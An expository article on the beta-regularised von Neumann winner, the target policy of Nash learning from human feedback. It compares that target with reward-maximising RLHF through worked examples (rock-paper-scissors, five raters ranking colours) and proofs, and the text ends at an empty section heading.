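# The beta-regularised von Neumann winner as a target policy for learning from human preferences

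## Pairwise preferences, reward models and the von Neumann winner

The β-regularised von Neumann winner is the policy, or model, that training a language model should arrive at, given data on which of two answers people prefer. It is the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to have their answers preferred and each is penalised for moving away from a fixed starting model. The game without the penalty comes from voting theory in the 1960s. The penalty comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of adjusting a language model to human judgements.

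### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model receives a prompt x, such as a request to summarise an article, and samples a response y from a probability distribution over all possible responses. A policy π is a rule that assigns such a distribution to each prompt. Most of the theory deals with one prompt at a time and omits x from the notation.

The training data are comparisons in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The preference function P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y', so P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to 1. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the convention of giving each response half a point when a rater cannot decide. The preference function does not show who disagrees with whom, so a value of 0.7 can mean that 70% of raters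 always pick y, or that every rater picks y 70% of the time.

Averaging the preference function over responses drawn from two policies gives the win rate of one policy against the other:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'), summed over all pairs y, y'.

Training starts from some existing model, the reference policy π_ref, and usually has to stay near it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give two reasons. Estimates of what people prefer are more accurate for the kind of response the reference policy produces, and the reference may be a policy already known to be safe. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the departure:

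KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

If a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy gives each probability 1/2, a policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has divergence 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, which is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. A policy that always gives the first response has divergence log 2, about 0.69, and a copy of the reference has zero. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in the first example changes 0.37 to 0.51. It is also infinite if π gives any probability to a response that the reference never produces. A policy under a KL penalty can therefore only reweight responses that the reference can produce.

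### Scores fitted to comparisons

RLHF in its common form has two steps. The first turns comparisons into scores. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a score r(y), and that score differences fix the preference probabilities:

P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))).

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call the Bradley–Terry model the most prevalent choice of reward model. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In an example from Munos and colleagues, responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have scores 0, log 9 and log 2. Under the model, raters prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability 9/10 and y₃ to y₁ with probability 2/3. Those are odds of 9 to 1 and 2 to 1, so raters must prefer y₂ to y₃ at odds of 9 to 2, a probability of 9/11.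 Real raters may prefer y₂ to y₃ with a different probability.

In the second step the learned score serves as a reward. Training looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. This reward-maximising target has a closed form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

If π° is the policy on the right and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1, then r(y) = β·log(π°(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π, π°). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π°, where the divergence is zero, so π° maximises the objective.

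With the three scores above and a reference policy that gives each response probability 1/3, β = 1 yields probabilities of 1/12, 9/12 and 2/12. The second response's probability rises to 94 per cent at β = 0.5 and falls to 55 per cent at β = 2. All the probability moves to the response with the highest score as β shrinks towards zero, and the policy approaches the reference as β grows. For a real language model, Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute, so training approaches the target by gradient steps.

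### Majorities that run in a circle

Scores put responses in a line, and a group's preferences need not form one. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters, each of whom has a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| B | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| C | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

Raters A and C prefer y₁ to y₂, B and C prefer y₂ to y₃, and A and B prefer y₃ to y₁, so each of these preferences has probability 2/3. Bradley–Terry scores would have to satisfy r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁) to reproduce them, which is impossible. The example does not depend on whether individuals also hold circular preferences, which is an old research question.

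A fitting procedure still returns scores. If raters see the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every response the same score and predicts 1/2 for each comparison. Suppose instead that y₁ makes up half of the responses drawn for comparison and the other two a quarter each. Then y₃ is compared more often with the response it beats than with the one it loses to, and the fitted scores rank y₃ first, y₁ second and y₂ last, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot capture the preference function exactly, the fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the responses. The preference function itself does not depend on that policy, although an estimate of it from limited data still can.

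How much this matters depends on how often majorities cycle. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response in head-to-head comparison, and the three raters above have none. Such cases seem to be unusual in political elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. It also cites simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three alternatives but only 59 per cent with fifty. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar decline for web search. In experiments that drew sets of ranking rules from a pool of 136 and compared them through simulated clicks, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. Neither setting involves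 language models, but a prompt admits far more than fifty responses, so the election results give little reassurance that a Condorcet winner will usually exist.

### A game between two policies

Without a Condorcet winner, it is unclear what "best" should mean. One old answer is the response with the highest Borda score, which is its average win rate against the other responses. Such a response always exists, and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to evenly sampled pairs ranks the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Dudík and colleagues object that adding copies of a response can change which response scores highest.

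An alternative comes from game theory. Two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. The first receives the win rate P(π ≻ π') and the second receives P(π' ≻ π). The payoffs always sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and it is symmetric because both players have the same options and the same payoff rule. For a given prompt, choosing a single response is a pure strategy, while a policy is a mixed strategy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

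With pure strategies the three-rater game has no equilibrium. A player who commits to one response can guarantee a win rate of only 1/3, since the opponent has a reply that two raters in three prefer. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that randomisation removes the disadvantage of committing first:

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π') = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π').

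The left side is the win rate v that the first player can guarantee. By symmetry, the second player can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to 1 − v, the right side. The two sides are equal, so v = 1 − v and v is one half.

Some policy therefore always has a win rate of at least one half against every other policy. Dudík and colleagues named it the von Neumann winner. A candidate only needs to be tested against single responses, because its win rate against a mixed policy is a weighted average of its win rates against single responses. In the three-rater cycle, the policy that gives each response probability 1/3 is a von Neumann winner. Against any single response, it is equally likely to pick a response with a win rate of 1/2, 2/3 or 1/3, so its overall win rate is 1/2.

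If a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner gives it probability 1, however narrow the majority. Any other policy would lose to it more often than not and so fail the definition. With two responses and a 51 to 49 split, the von Neumann winner always produces the response that the 51 per cent prefer, so it does not give each group a proportional share.

The von Neumann winner can also exclude the response with the best average record. Dudík and colleagues construct a game with five responses in which the fourth has the highest Borda score, winning 55 per cent of its comparisons with the other four. The von Neumann winner splits all its probability equally among the first three responses, and that mixture beats the fourth 51.7 per cent of the time.

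### From maximal lotteries to language models

Germain Kreweras proposed the same idea in voting theory half a century earlier, in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it independently in 1984. They used lotteries over candidates and majority margins, where a margin is the share of voters who prefer one candidate minus the share who prefer the other. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every candidate is zero or more. Since the margin is 2·P(y ≻ y') − 1, this is equivalent to a win rate of at least one half against every candidate.

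The early versions differ in how they treat the size of a majority. As Brandl and colleagues note, Kreweras used only the sign of each margin, while Fishburn's definition also covers the version that uses the margin itself. The von Neumann winner is the version that uses the margin itself. To see the difference, suppose that three of seven raters rank y₁ over y₂ over y₃, three rank y₃ over y₁ over y₂, and one ranks y₂ over y₃ over y₁. The majorities form a cycle again, but y₁ beats y₂ by six to one and the other two contests end four to three. The sign-only version gives each response probability 1/3, while the von Neumann winner gives y₃ 5/7 and the others 1/7 each. It favours y₃ because an opponent could exploit much weight on y₂ by playing y₁, and y₃ is the only response that beats y₁.

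Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered maximal lotteries or close variants of them. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, trace several of these rediscoveries and restate that there is exactly one maximal lottery if every voter has a strict ranking and the number of voters is odd. With an even number there may be many. For example, if there are two voters with opposite rankings, every lottery is maximal.

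Dudík and colleagues cite neither Kreweras nor Fishburn. They came to the idea through dueling bandits, a learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. In their contextual version, the algorithm first sees information that affects which option is better, such as a description of a web user. A policy in their paper assigns one option to each context, and the von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over such policies. They also sampled more than a million preference matrices from the search data. No von Neumann winner for these matrices put probability on more than five options, and the vast majority put it on one or three.

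Choosing a response to a prompt is much like choosing an option in a context, and Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models under the name Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of a reward model, they train a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y'), so it can represent cyclic preferences. They then search for the equilibrium policy of the game this model defines. They apply the KL penalty from RLHF to both players, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues call that equilibrium policy the β-regularised von Neumann winner.

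## The beta-regularised von Neumann winner in a three-response cycle

### The penalised game

In the game of Munos and colleagues, a player who chooses policy π against an opponent's policy π' receives

P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β·KL(π, π_ref) + β·KL(π', π_ref).

A penalty for departing from the reference is subtracted from each player's payoff and added to the opponent's. The two payoffs therefore sum to 1, as they do without the penalty. The amount added to a player's payoff depends only on the opponent's policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best for that player. If both players use the same policy, the penalties cancel and each player's payoff is one half.

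Tiapkin and colleagues define the regularised winner, π*, as the policy that both players use in the symmetric equilibrium of this game. It also maximises the payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent.

The weight β sets how much a policy must raise its win rate to justify a given divergence from the reference. Suppose the reference produces two responses equally often. At β = 0.1, always giving one of them incurs a penalty of 0.069, so doing so is worthwhile only if it raises the win rate by about seven percentage points.

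Munos and colleagues average both the win rate and the divergence over prompts. If a policy can set its distribution for each prompt separately, each prompt is a separate game, which is why the theory can work with a single prompt. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so it may be unable to reach the equilibrium for every prompt at once.

### The equilibrium equation

Suppose the opponent's policy π' is fixed. The player then maximises

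Σ π(y) P(y ≻ π') − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where P(y ≻ π') is the win rate of the single response y against π'. This is the objective of the reward-maximising target with the win rate in place of the learned score, so it has the same kind of solution. The best response to π' is the policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π')/β). In the symmetric equilibrium π* is the best response to itself:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β).

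The unknown policy appears on both sides of the equation because the reward of a response is its win rate against that policy. This reward changes with the policy, unlike a learned reward, which stays fixed.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a response's probability can grow or shrink by a factor of at most e^(1/β) relative to the reference. This gives some protection where preference data are thin, which is one reason to have a reference. Suppose a preference model wrongly rates a garbled text above everything else, and the reference produces that text once in a million samples. At β = 1 the regularised winner produces it fewer than three times in a million. At β = 0.1 the maximum factor is about 22,000, so the text could make up as much as 2.2 per cent of samples. At β = 0.01 the bound exceeds 100 per cent and rules nothing out.

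### Rock, paper, scissors

A small cycle shows how the equation behaves. Three responses are called rock, paper and scissors, and every rater prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. The reference gives them probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If a policy gives them probabilities r, p and s, the win rates against it are r/2 + s for rock, r + p/2 for paper and p + s/2 for scissors. Solving the equilibrium equation numerically gives the three middle rows of this table:

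| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Divergence from reference | Win rate against reference | Lowest win rate against a single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| π* at β = 1 | 0.782 | 0.144 | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.525 | 0.146 |
| π* at β = 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.424 | 0.189 | 0.451 | 0.582 | 0.401 |
| π* at β = 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.347 | 0.319 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.493 |
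| Von Neumann winner | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At β = 1 the policy is still close to the reference, and an opponent who always plays paper beats it 85 per cent of the time. At β = 0.01 no single response wins more than 50.7 per cent of the time against it. The policy's win rate against the reference is higher at β = 0.1 than at either of the other values, because there the policy leans towards paper and the reference mostly plays rock.

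It may seem odd that paper leads at β = 0.1, since the reference favours rock and the cycle itself treats the three responses alike. Dividing the equilibrium equation for one response by the equation for another gives

log(p/r) = −log 8 + (1 − 3s)/(2β),
log(s/r) = −log 8 + (3p − 1)/(2β).

Paper's advantage over rock in win rate depends only on the share of scissors, because scissors beat paper and lose to rock. The reference favours rock over paper by eight to one, so paper needs a higher win rate than rock to hold a comparable share, which requires scissors' share to be below one third. Scissors start from the same disadvantage, and their win rate exceeds rock's only when paper's share is above one third. The reference's bias towards rock therefore raises paper's share above one third and lowers scissors' share below it.

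For small β, the probabilities to first order are 1/3 for rock, 1/3 + 1.39β for paper and 1/3 − 1.39β for scissors. As β falls, paper overtakes rock at about β = 0.132, where both have probability 0.425. Evenly sampled pairs in a cycle produce equal scores, so the reward-maximising target would stay at the reference for every β.

The margin P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 and β enter the equilibrium equation only through their ratio. In the cycle of three raters from the previous section, each win is by a two-thirds majority rather than certain, so every margin is a third as large as in rock-paper-scissors. The two cycles therefore have the same equilibria when β is also a third as large for the raters, and the middle solution above occurs at β = 0.033. So it is hard to judge a value of β without knowing how lopsided the preferences are.

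An obvious way to solve the equation is to start from the reference policy and repeatedly replace the current policy with the best response to it. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies groups of models that learn from one another, with a single model as a special case. His results imply that this procedure converges for a single model whenever β is greater than 1/2. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, it does not converge. The best response to the reference plays paper 80 per cent of the time, the best response to that policy plays scissors 88 per cent of the time, and the next plays rock more than 99 per cent of the time. The one after that plays paper again, 95 per cent of the time. Training methods such as Nash-MD have to damp these swings.

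### Why there is only one equilibrium

The equation has a solution even though the iteration fails. The map from a policy to its best response is continuous and takes the set of policies into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy is its own best response. Vojnović uses this argument, while Munos and colleagues prove that a solution exists using a minimax theorem for payoffs that are concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's.

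Uniqueness takes a few lines. Suppose that π and σ both solve the equilibrium equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting one equation from the other gives, for every response y,

log π(y) − log σ(y) = [P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ σ)]/β + c,

where c does not depend on y. Let d(y) = π(y) − σ(y), multiply both sides by d(y) and sum over y. The left side becomes KL(π, σ) + KL(σ, π). The constant drops out because the values of d sum to zero. What remains on the right is

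(1/β) Σ d(y) d(y') P(y ≻ y'), summed over all pairs y, y'.

Swapping the names y and y' leaves this sum unchanged, so we can replace P(y ≻ y') with the average of P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y), which is 1/2. The sum then equals half the square of Σ d(y), which is zero. The two divergences therefore sum to zero, and since neither can be negative, π and σ are the same policy.

The players also cannot use different policies in equilibrium. In a constant-sum game, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. If (π, σ) were an equilibrium, (σ, π) would be one by symmetry, and so would (π, π) and (σ, σ). The argument above shows that these last two are identical, so π = σ. Munos and colleagues prove the same result with a general theorem on games with concave payoffs, and their proof relies on the same cancellation.

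The proof uses β only as a divisor, so it holds for every positive value. It fails at β = 0, where the penalty no longer forces the two solutions to coincide. It also assumes that both players have the same preference function. Vojnović gives an example with three fixed points, in which two models trained on different preferences respond to each other.

### Which opponents can beat it

The regularised winner has a weaker guarantee than the von Neumann winner, and it depends on how far the opponent strays from the reference.

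The derivation reuses an identity from the reward-maximising target. Against a fixed opponent, the payoff of any policy falls short of the best possible payoff by β times the KL divergence from that policy to the best response. The best response to π* is π* itself, with a payoff of one half, so any other policy π' receives

P_β(π' ≻ π*) = 1/2 − β·KL(π', π*).

Writing out the penalties and rearranging gives an exact expression for the win rate:

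P(π* ≻ π') = 1/2 + β·[KL(π*, π_ref) − KL(π', π_ref) + KL(π', π*)].

The last divergence cannot be negative, and dropping it leaves the bound

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + β·[KL(π*, π_ref) − KL(π', π_ref)].

The exact expression shows that π* strictly beats every other policy that is at least as close to the reference. The reference itself has zero divergence, so π* beats it unless the two coincide. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, the bound guarantees π* a win rate of at least 0.545 against the reference, and the actual rate is 0.582.

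An opponent that strays further can win. A policy that always gives the response y has a divergence of log(1/π_ref(y)), so

P(π* ≻ y) ≥ 1/2 − β·log(1/π_ref(y)).

Vojnović states this as an approximate form of the maximal lottery, with a shortfall of at most β·log(1/m), where m is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any response. For a fixed number of responses, this bound is smallest when the reference gives them all equal probability, and it then equals β times the logarithm of the number of responses. Against always-paper with β = 0.1, the bound allows a win rate as low as 0.27, while the win rate in the table is 0.401.

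The bound can be useless for long texts. If the reference gives each of 100 successive tokens (words or pieces of words) a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of 2^(−100) and log(1/π_ref(y)) is about 69. At β = 0.1 the bound allows a shortfall of 6.9, although win rates lie between 0 and 1. The bound is informative only if β is below about 0.007.

This weakness is in the target itself, so a better proof would not remove it. Suppose every rater prefers one text to any other, but its probability under the reference policy is far below e^-10. At β = 0.1, the regularised winner can raise that probability by a factor of at most e^10, so it still almost never produces the text, and raters prefer the text to almost all of the winner's responses.

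The guarantee is more informative for policies that favour a kind of text. Suppose one in a hundred of the reference policy's responses is polite. A policy that samples from the reference but keeps only polite responses then has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, however long the responses are. At β = 0.01, the regularised winner's win rate against this policy is at least 45.4 per cent. At β = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is only 3.9 per cent.

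For large β the factor e^(1/β) is close to 1, so the regularised winner approaches the reference. As β goes to zero, the bound shows that the shortfall against each response vanishes, so the limit is a von Neumann winner, at least among the responses that the reference can produce. If there are several von Neumann winners, the limit is the one closest to the reference. Let w be any of them. No policy beats w more than half the time, so P(π* ≻ w) is at most one half, and the bound then gives KL(π*, π_ref) ≤ KL(w, π_ref). This holds for every β, and so also in the limit. With two voters who have opposite rankings, every policy is a von Neumann winner, and the regularised winner is the reference at every β.

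### Two responses and the reward target

With only two responses there can be no cycle, and the equilibrium has a formula. Let p be the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, and let q be the probability that the policy gives to y₁. The win rate of y₁ against the policy is q/2 + p(1 − q), and that of y₂ is (1 − p)q + (1 − q)/2. The difference between them is p − 1/2, whatever q is. The equilibrium equation then gives

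log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (p − 1/2)/β.

The left side is the log-odds of y₁, which the penalised game shifts from its reference value by (p − 1/2)/β. Under the Bradley–Terry model the two scores differ by logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), so the reward-maximising target shifts the log-odds by logit(p)/β. This comparison follows from the two closed forms in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025).

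The two shifts are proportional when opinion is nearly even. There logit(p) is approximately 4(p − 1/2), so the reward-maximising target moves four times as far at the same β. They separate as p approaches 1. The game's shift can never exceed 1/(2β), while the reward's shift has no bound. In this table β is 0.1 and the reference gives y₁ a probability of only 0.01:

| Raters who prefer y₁ | Log-odds shift, regularised winner | Log-odds shift, reward target | Probability of y₁, regularised winner | Probability of y₁, reward target |
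|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 2.0 | 8.5 | 6.9% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 22.0 | 35.5% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 4.9 | 46.0 | 57.6% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 5.0 | no limit | 60.0% | 100% |

The unbounded shift makes the reward-maximising target sensitive to small samples. If all 20 raters choose y₁, the best-fitting score difference is infinite and the target does not depend on the reference at any β, even though the true preference probability might be 0.9. In the penalised game, using 1 instead of 0.9 changes the log-odds by 1 at β = 0.1.

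The bounded shift is a disadvantage when raters really do agree. If all raters prefer a response that the reference produces one time in a thousand, the regularised winner at β = 0.1 gives it a probability of only 13 per cent. Halving β raises this to 96 per cent, but it also doubles the shift for every narrow majority. Changing β cannot make the two targets match across the whole range of p, because only one of the shifts is linear in p.

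The regularised winner still differs from the reward-maximising target when there are more responses, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters perfectly. Take the previous section's three responses, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The regularised winner gives them probabilities of 0.27, 0.42 and 0.31, while the reward-maximising target gives the second response a probability of 0.75.

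Munos and colleagues use these scores to show that, when the allowed policies are restricted, the policy with the highest expected score can lose to another more often than it wins. In their example, a policy must produce y₁ twice as often as y₂. Among the policies that do, the one with probabilities (2/3, 1/3, 0) has the highest expected score, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving y₃. But always giving y₃ beats it with probability 50/99, just over half. They note that a KL penalty can act as a soft version of such a restriction.

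### Exploitability

Training rarely reaches the equilibrium exactly, so researchers need a measure of how far a policy is from it. The exploitability of a policy π is the amount by which the best response to π beats one half in the penalised game:

exploitability(π) = max over π' of P_β(π' ≻ π) − 1/2.

Tiapkin and colleagues define the same quantity from the other player's side, as one half minus the worst payoff that π can receive. They count a policy as an ε-approximate regularised winner if its exploitability is at most ε. Zhou and colleagues use the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain, so it is twice the exploitability when both use π.

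The identity from the reward-maximising target gives a simpler expression. Let b be the best response to π. Against π, any policy π' falls short of b by β·KL(π', b). One such policy is π itself, which receives exactly one half, so

exploitability(π) = β·KL(π, b).

The divergence is zero only if π is its own best response, which means that π is the regularised winner.

In rock-paper-scissors at β = 0.1, the best response to the reference is (0.194, 0.805, 0.001). It wins 78.1 per cent of comparisons with the reference and has a payoff of 0.641 after a penalty of 0.140. The exploitability of the reference is therefore 0.141. The even mixture, which no opponent can beat in the original game, has an exploitability of 0.051 in the regularised game. Every response has a win rate of one half against the even mixture, so the best response is the reference, which incurs no penalty.

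A low exploitability also means that the policy is close to the target. The regularised winner is one possible opponent of π, and its payoff against π is 1/2 + β·KL(π, π*). The best response does at least as well, so

KL(π, π*) ≤ exploitability(π)/β.

The division by β makes the bound loose when β is small. An exploitability of 0.01 limits the divergence to 0.1 at β = 0.1 but only to 1 at β = 0.01. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly in small games with a known preference function, but not for a full-size language model, because the best response, like the reward-maximising target, involves a sum over every possible text.

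### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists arrived at nearly the same equation while modelling people who make mistakes. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) considered players who choose according to relative expected payoffs, sometimes miss the best option, and assume that others do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point of this process. In the most common version, called logit, a player chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(expected payoff / noise level).

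One way to generate such choices is to add random noise to every payoff and pick the option with the highest total. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) describes the noise as Gumbel-distributed and explains that finding the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with this noise amounts to solving the game with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many options. The KL divergence from an even reference is a constant minus the entropy, so the entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with that reference.

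A non-uniform reference policy only adds a fixed bonus of β·log π_ref(y) to each response's win rate against π. If we then add independent Gumbel noise of scale β and choose the response with the highest total, the probability of choosing y is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/β). This distribution is the best response to π in the penalised game. Zhou and colleagues accordingly call the regularised winner a quantal response equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term and describes the winner's equation as the common target of the algorithms in this line of work.

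Because of this link, existing results on logit equilibria apply here. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the noise vanishes, logit equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in generic games this process selects a single one. In the preference game, the selected equilibrium is the von Neumann winner closest to the reference. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) shows that the logit equilibrium is also unique at every positive noise level in zero-sum games with many players on a network, although such games can have more than one Nash equilibrium.

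In experiments with people, β measures the noise in the players' choices, and McKelvey and Palfrey estimated it from data by maximum likelihood. In language-model training, no player makes errors, and the developer chooses β to set how much win rate to give up to stay near the reference policy.

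## Five raters, three responses: where the targets differ

With two responses, the regularised winner and the reward-maximising target shift the reference in the same direction and differ only in how far. A third response can make them disagree about which response should come first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five raters rank three colours:

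| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three | Blue | Red | Green |

Three of the five raters prefer blue to red, and the same three prefer blue to green, so blue is the Condorcet winner. All five prefer red to green. The majority preferences form no cycle and rank blue first, red second and green last.

Red still has the best average record. It wins seven of its ten comparisons, five against green and two against blue, while blue wins six and green two. Red's lead over blue comes entirely from green, which all five raters place below red but only three place below blue.

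### Why pooled scores follow the Borda count

A reward model trained on these raters' choices will rank red first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, however much the raters disagree. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model receives only the pooled choices, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less, even to students who need it.

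The result follows from one equation. At the best fit, a small change to any single score cannot make the data more probable. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each response y,

Σ P(y ≻ y') = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))), with both sums over the other responses y'.

The left side is the total of y's actual win rates, and the right side is the total that the scores predict. The scores may predict every individual pair wrongly, but they must predict each response's average win rate correctly. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores and the actual averages rank the responses in the same order.

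Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. They add a small penalty on large scores, because without it the best-fitting scores can be infinite when one response always wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives the corresponding equation with the penalty included. The penalty adds a term proportional to r(y) on the right-hand side, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

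The solution without a penalty for the five raters scores red 0.31 above blue and blue 1.24 above green. These scores imply that 58 per cent of raters prefer red to blue and 82 per cent prefer red to green. The actual figures are 40 and 100 per cent. The first estimate is 18 points too high and the second 18 points too low, so the errors cancel in red's average.

The winner therefore depends on how the two red supporters rank blue and green. Suppose they really prefer blue to green. If they answer honestly, blue has eight wins and red has seven. They can put red first by claiming to prefer green. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport in this way.

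### Three targets for the same raters

The table compares the targets with a reference policy that gives each colour probability 1/3. In the three middle rows β is 0.1.

| Policy | Red | Blue | Green | Win rate against reference | Win rate against always-blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| Reward-maximising target | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.630 | 0.405 |
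| Best response to the reference | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.604 | 0.433 |
| Regularised winner | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.573 | 0.464 |
| Von Neumann winner | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.567 | 0.500 |

The best response to the reference maximises the actual win rate against the reference, minus the KL penalty, and involves no reward model. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a training method of this kind. Munos and colleagues describe it as optimising preferences against a fixed opponent, using comparisons collected in advance, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes its objective as the win rate against a reference policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also trains without a separate reward model, but its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, so its target is still the reward-maximising one.

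Even without Bradley–Terry scores, red leads in the best response to the reference. If the opponent produces green with probability g, red's win rate against that opponent exceeds blue's by

g/2 − 0.1.

Red therefore does better than blue whenever the opponent produces green more than a fifth of the time. The reference produces green a third of the time, and as a fixed opponent it continues to do so however good the trained policy becomes. In the penalised game, the opponent is as good as the policy and produces green only 5 per cent of the time, so blue does better than red by 0.074.

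A second round of training shows the same effect. The best response to the reference has almost stopped producing green, and the best response to that policy gives blue a probability of 0.70 and red 0.29. So replacing the reward model with a preference model puts the majority's choice first only if the opponent also adapts.

The two policies that favour red have the highest win rates against the reference. A developer who compares the trained model only with its starting point would choose the reward-maximising target, even though the regularised winner beats that target 53.5 per cent of the time.

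Misreporting also affects the regularised winner less than the reward-maximising target. When the two red supporters falsely rank green above blue, the reward-maximising target's probability for blue falls from 0.98 to 0.05, while the regularised winner's falls only from 0.73 to 0.64. The false ranking still helps the red supporters under the regularised winner, raising red's probability from 0.27 to 0.31, but blue remains the most likely response.

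### How much of the difference is due to β

The first two targets are more similar than they look. Rewards are differences in log-odds and win rates are probabilities, so the same β has a different effect on each target. Red leads blue by 0.31 in reward but by only 0.067 in win rate against the reference. At β = 0.46, the reward-maximising target gives red a probability of 0.65, blue 0.33 and green 0.02, which matches the best response to the reference at β = 0.1 to two decimal places. With a uniform reference, no value of β makes the reward-maximising target give blue the highest probability.

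The regularised winner does not put blue first at every β either. Red and blue tie when the policy gives green exactly 0.2, which leaves 0.4 for each of the others. If r, b and g are the three probabilities, the equilibrium equation also requires

log(b/g) = (0.1 + r/2)/β.

At the tie this becomes log 2 = 0.3/β, so β is about 0.43. Above that value, red leads in the regularised winner too. At β = 1, the regularised winner gives red 0.372, blue 0.359 and green 0.270, while the best response to the reference gives 0.377, 0.353 and 0.270. A heavy penalty keeps the opponent close to the reference, so a policy competing against itself is in nearly the same position as one competing against the reference.

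Red's lead is never more than about 1.3 percentage points. But it shows that the game's tendency to favour Condorcet winners at small β does not automatically carry over to the penalised version. The threshold also depends on the margins, and would fall to about 0.22 if all the majorities in the example were half as lopsided.

### Training small and larger models on the two objectives

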